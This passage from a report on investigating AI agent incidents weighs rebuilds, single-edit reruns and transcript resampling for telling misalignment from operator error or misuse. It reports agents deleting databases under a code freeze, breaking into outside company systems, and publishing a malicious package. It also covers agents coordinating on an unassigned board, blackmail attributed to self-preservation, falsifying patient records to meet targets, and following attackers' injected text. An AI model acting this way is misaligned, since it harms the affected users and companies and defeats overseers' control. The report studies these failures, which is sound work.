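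The models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the claim that the shared database contributed to the loss.

But the models behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in its 6 main sessions or in 60 repeats. GPT-5.6-sol didn't wipe them in any of its three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in one of three. Most of the deletions must have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside commercial coding products, both asked for permission because of the freeze. An analyst could cite this experiment as evidence of operator error, because the shared database made the loss possible for every model, or of misalignment, because some models avoided it.

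The data may also have been lost in a different way in the original incident than in the rebuild. In the rebuild, running tests to check a repair destroys the data as a side effect, and a careful engineer might run those tests. If Lemkin's agent instead issued a command that plainly altered the database, it had more warning than the agents in the rebuild, and the rebuild would make its conduct look more innocent than it was. A better test of misalignment would keep the shared database and remove the freeze. If the models deleted the records equally often with and without the freeze, the instruction had no effect on their behavior.

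### What 108 rebuilds found

Wang and colleagues made 108 rebuilds. Each of the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. The results supported the reported cause in 32 rebuilds and pointed the same way in 23 more, without enough evidence to be sure. Two others produced harm but had no control for comparison. In the remaining 51, none of the five models caused harm.

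The paper's main runs reproduced the harm in 57 of 108 rebuilds (53%). Its headline figure of 89% also counts successes from further work on the 51 failures. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of these without any changes to the rebuild, and another 16 reproduced it after revisions, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a missing detail of the product. The controls received the same revisions, so these shouldn't create a false difference between the controls and the rebuilds. But revising only the failures will raise the success rate.

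Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task. That seems right for these rebuilds and models, but it doesn't mean the environment was 75% responsible for any particular incident. The percentages depend on what the researchers compared, which was a very wide range of situations and only five recent models. Adding weak models like Llama-3.1-8B would probably increase the models' share without changing anything about the original incidents. In 39 of the 108 rebuilds, the five models also split, so the choice of model could determine whether the harm occurred.

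Analysts can rebuild only part of some incidents. The Hugging Face attack began when OpenAI's agents started using a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and Wang and colleagues tested only that step. They ran 70 agents, half of which couldn't finish their task because another agent had their decryption key. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for their key, but none of 70 agents posted when the file listed a read-only mirror instead. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other workers. These results are good evidence that an available board can start the coordination and that a rule may not stop it. They don't explain why agents went on to attack another company, because an offline test couldn't recreate the flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure.

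### Changing one thing before the harmful step

The rebuilds test the hazard, so they provide little evidence of why an agent took the harmful step. Wang and colleagues used a method better suited to this question, making single edits just before that step in 208 harmful sessions. They had the same model choose what to do at that step five times with nothing changed and five times under each edit. They counted an edit as revealing a cause only if the fall in harm was too large to be chance and a neutral note didn't produce it.

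The table gives their main findings. A session can appear in more than one of the first five rows.

| Finding | Sessions | Evidence | What it suggests about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task asked for the step | 63 | Removing the request, or the pressure behind it, reduced harm | Operator error if the request was careless, misuse if the user wanted the harm, neither if the request was reasonable |
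| The agent never saw the hazard | 53 | A warning reduced harm, whether it came early or late | Operator error or incapacity; counts against misalignment |
| The user needed to repeat the rule | 32 | Restating it in the user's message reduced harm | Operator error if the rule was badly placed, misalignment if the agent disregarded it |
| The agent followed a third party's text, with no attacker | 21 | Removing the text reduced harm | Operator error or incapacity |
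| The agent followed an attacker's text | 13 | Removing the text reduced harm | Misuse by an outsider |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | 42 | Harm persisted under every edit, including a warning just before the step | Misalignment or incapacity |
| Rare slip | 14 | The model seldom repeated the step | Unclear |

The names of the findings are stronger than the evidence supports. "Never saw the hazard" means that a warning would have helped, but some of these agents had already read something that revealed the danger. "Saw the hazard" means that the model went ahead after the researchers inserted a warning in the rerun, whether or not the agent had any warning in the original session. The 42 sessions are therefore evidence of how a model responds to warnings, which helps in judging its dispositions, but not of what it knew when it first caused the harm.

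They are also weak evidence that the model understood the danger and disregarded it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of the 42, and either model may have failed to connect the warning with the command it was about to run. In a related experiment on whole sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm 58% of the time when a note stated only the hazard, but in only 1 of 40 sessions when the note also stated the consequence. The harm under the shorter note therefore looks more like a failure to work out what the hazard implied than indifference to it.

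The statistical rule may also put too many sessions among the 42. It required that the 95% intervals for the edited and unedited steps not overlap. With five repeats on each side, that happens only if harm falls from five out of five to zero. A session with harm in four of the five unedited repeats could not pass this test, even if a warning prevented the harm every time, yet four out of five was enough to qualify for "saw the hazard, acted anyway". Unless the researchers ran extra repeats for these sessions, some of the 42 could be cases where a warning prevented the harm.

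Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes when any one of them would have been enough to produce the harm. *AUDITA* (2026) describes two planning agents that produce the same unsafe plan, which a robot then carries out. Changing either planner's output alone prevents nothing, so a test of single changes would suggest that neither planner was a cause. *HANSARD* (2026) finds the same problem when it removes agents from a group one at a time. Lawyers face it when two fires merge and either alone would have done the damage. If the user's request and a third party's text would each have led an agent to the harmful step, an investigator would have to remove both at once to see their effect.

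In 62 of the 118 sessions with an identified cause, two or more edits each prevented much of the harm. A few of the 62 may have had only one cause, detected twice, since "never saw the hazard" already requires both an early and a late warning to work. But the published totals imply that at least 22 sessions had both of the most common causes: the task asked for the step, and a warning would have helped.

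No experiment can assign a single label to sessions like these. Either a different request from the user or a warning to the agent would probably have prevented the harm, and the evidence for both is equally good. More reruns would make the analyst more certain of each cause but give no reason to choose one over the other.

### Would another team get the same answer?

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 of the incidents from their records without seeing the existing versions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent, harm occurred in 11 of 30 incident sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old, and in none of the controls for either. Although these totals were almost identical, the two sets agreed on whether an incident repeated for only 6 of the 11. Chance alone would produce agreement on about six if each set repeated the same share of incidents, anywhere from a third to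 two-thirds.

Eleven incidents are too few to establish how reliable rebuilding is, but this is the closest thing to an inter-rater test of the method, and the result is not encouraging. Because the totals matched, comparing only them would have missed the disagreement, as can happen in reviews of hospital deaths.

Missing context is probably one reason why rebuilds differ. Twelve rebuilds never reproduced the harm, even after revisions. Seven of these involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and the reports described the command but little of what the agent had read beforehand. One was a version of the Kiro outage. That rebuild's failure to reproduce the harm doesn't support either Amazon's account or the employees', because current models might be more careful than Kiro was, the missing conversation might have mattered, or the rebuild might have tested the wrong cause.

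Some of the successful rebuilds have faults too. In seven, every control differed from the incident copy in more than the hazard, so the other differences may have caused part of the measured effect. In two others, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. Analysts can learn from those two rebuilds that the server was dangerous, but almost nothing about the model.

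Since reports rarely identify the original model, the experiments use current models instead. A positive result therefore shows that the hazard can produce the harm today. This makes the reported explanation more plausible, but it can't show that the original agent acted for the same reason.

Even a saved copy of the original environment may not be enough to reproduce an incident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, using snapshots that passed a check for being identical to the originals. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases, and at 20% they differed in 20 of 24. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The test used a fixed script instead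 of an AI model, and the final outcome never changed, so the practical importance is unclear. But it shows that reruns can match one another and still differ from the original.

### Rerunning the original model

A developer with the full log and the original model can avoid much of this guesswork. For its September assessment of the security-test incidents, Anthropic cut off the real transcripts at important moments, edited the evidence and let the models continue.

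The reruns helped to separate explanations that couldn't be separated by reading the log. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it knew was real, engaged with the company's system in about 69% of unedited reruns. Adding a record showing that the business was long established made almost no difference (67%). A banner saying that access wasn't permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's assumption that it had permission therefore mattered much more than whether it thought the company was real. It was still reckless not to check, but it did respond when told to stop.

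Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, was rerun from the point where it committed to publishing a malicious package. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the test in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. These reruns are better evidence of misalignment than the model's written reasoning, because they show that recognising a possible danger did little to restrain it.

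Rerunning an incident from the same point with different models adds evidence about their dispositions. Mythos 5 held back on its next turn in about 23% of reruns, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, always held back. The set-up alone can't explain this difference, because all three models were given the same transcript. The fact that Mythos 5 sometimes held back also suggests that it could have done otherwise, as the definition of misalignment requires. But the ranking of the models varied between incidents, and in another transcript Opus 5 almost never held back. Even if every model had gone ahead, Mythos 5 could still have been misaligned, since the models might all share the same fault.

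That other transcript came from an unreleased research model that broke into an outside system, recognised that it belonged to a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An analyst who saw only the original log might have concluded that the model reliably respected limits. The reruns also have weaknesses. They kept the model's earlier harmful actions in view, which may have encouraged it to continue, and in longer reruns another Claude model simulated the tools' replies.

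Resampling can also test whether a motive that appears in a model's reasoning affected its decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this in scenarios where models resorted to blackmail. Removing statements about self-preservation from the reasoning was easy and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Someone reading the transcripts could have recorded self-preservation as the motive even though it made little difference.

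### Changing the user's instruction

Another useful experiment keeps the environment and model fixed and changes what the user says. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with rules the agent should follow. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial has 30 eligible patients and a target of 50, and it can edit the patients' records. Each scenario has one version in which the user insists on the result and another in which the user only mentions that it would be desirable.

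Rerunning an incident without the user's insistence can show whether that insistence helps explain why the agent broke the rules. It explains much less if the agent breaks them just as often without it. gpt-oss-120b broke the rules in 45% of runs when the user insisted and 28% when the user didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 43% and 45%, respectively, and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. Each figure comes from 40 runs, so a small difference means little. The user doesn't ask the agent to break a rule in either version, so even a violation under insistence isn't misuse by the user.

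In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed only the part of the instructions that stated what the agent was allowed to touch. The share of runs in which Claude Code went beyond its task rose from 0% to 17.1%. Users can't be expected to list everything an agent must leave alone, though an analyst could still call the omission operator error. An agent that deletes the only copy of someone's passwords while tidying a folder has used poor judgement, even if a clearer instruction would have prevented the deletion.

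The same experiments show why "the model" can be too broad an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which agent product it was running in. Rates were lowest in a product that asks before continuing. A rerun that changes both the model and the product can't show which of them made the difference.

None of these experiments can show what a user intended. A spy and a security tester could type the same request, and an agent that received only that text could not tell them apart. Rerunning the Claude Code espionage campaign without the cover story could show whether Claude would have refused an honest request, and so how far the deception excuses Claude, but not whether the people behind the campaign meant to steal data.
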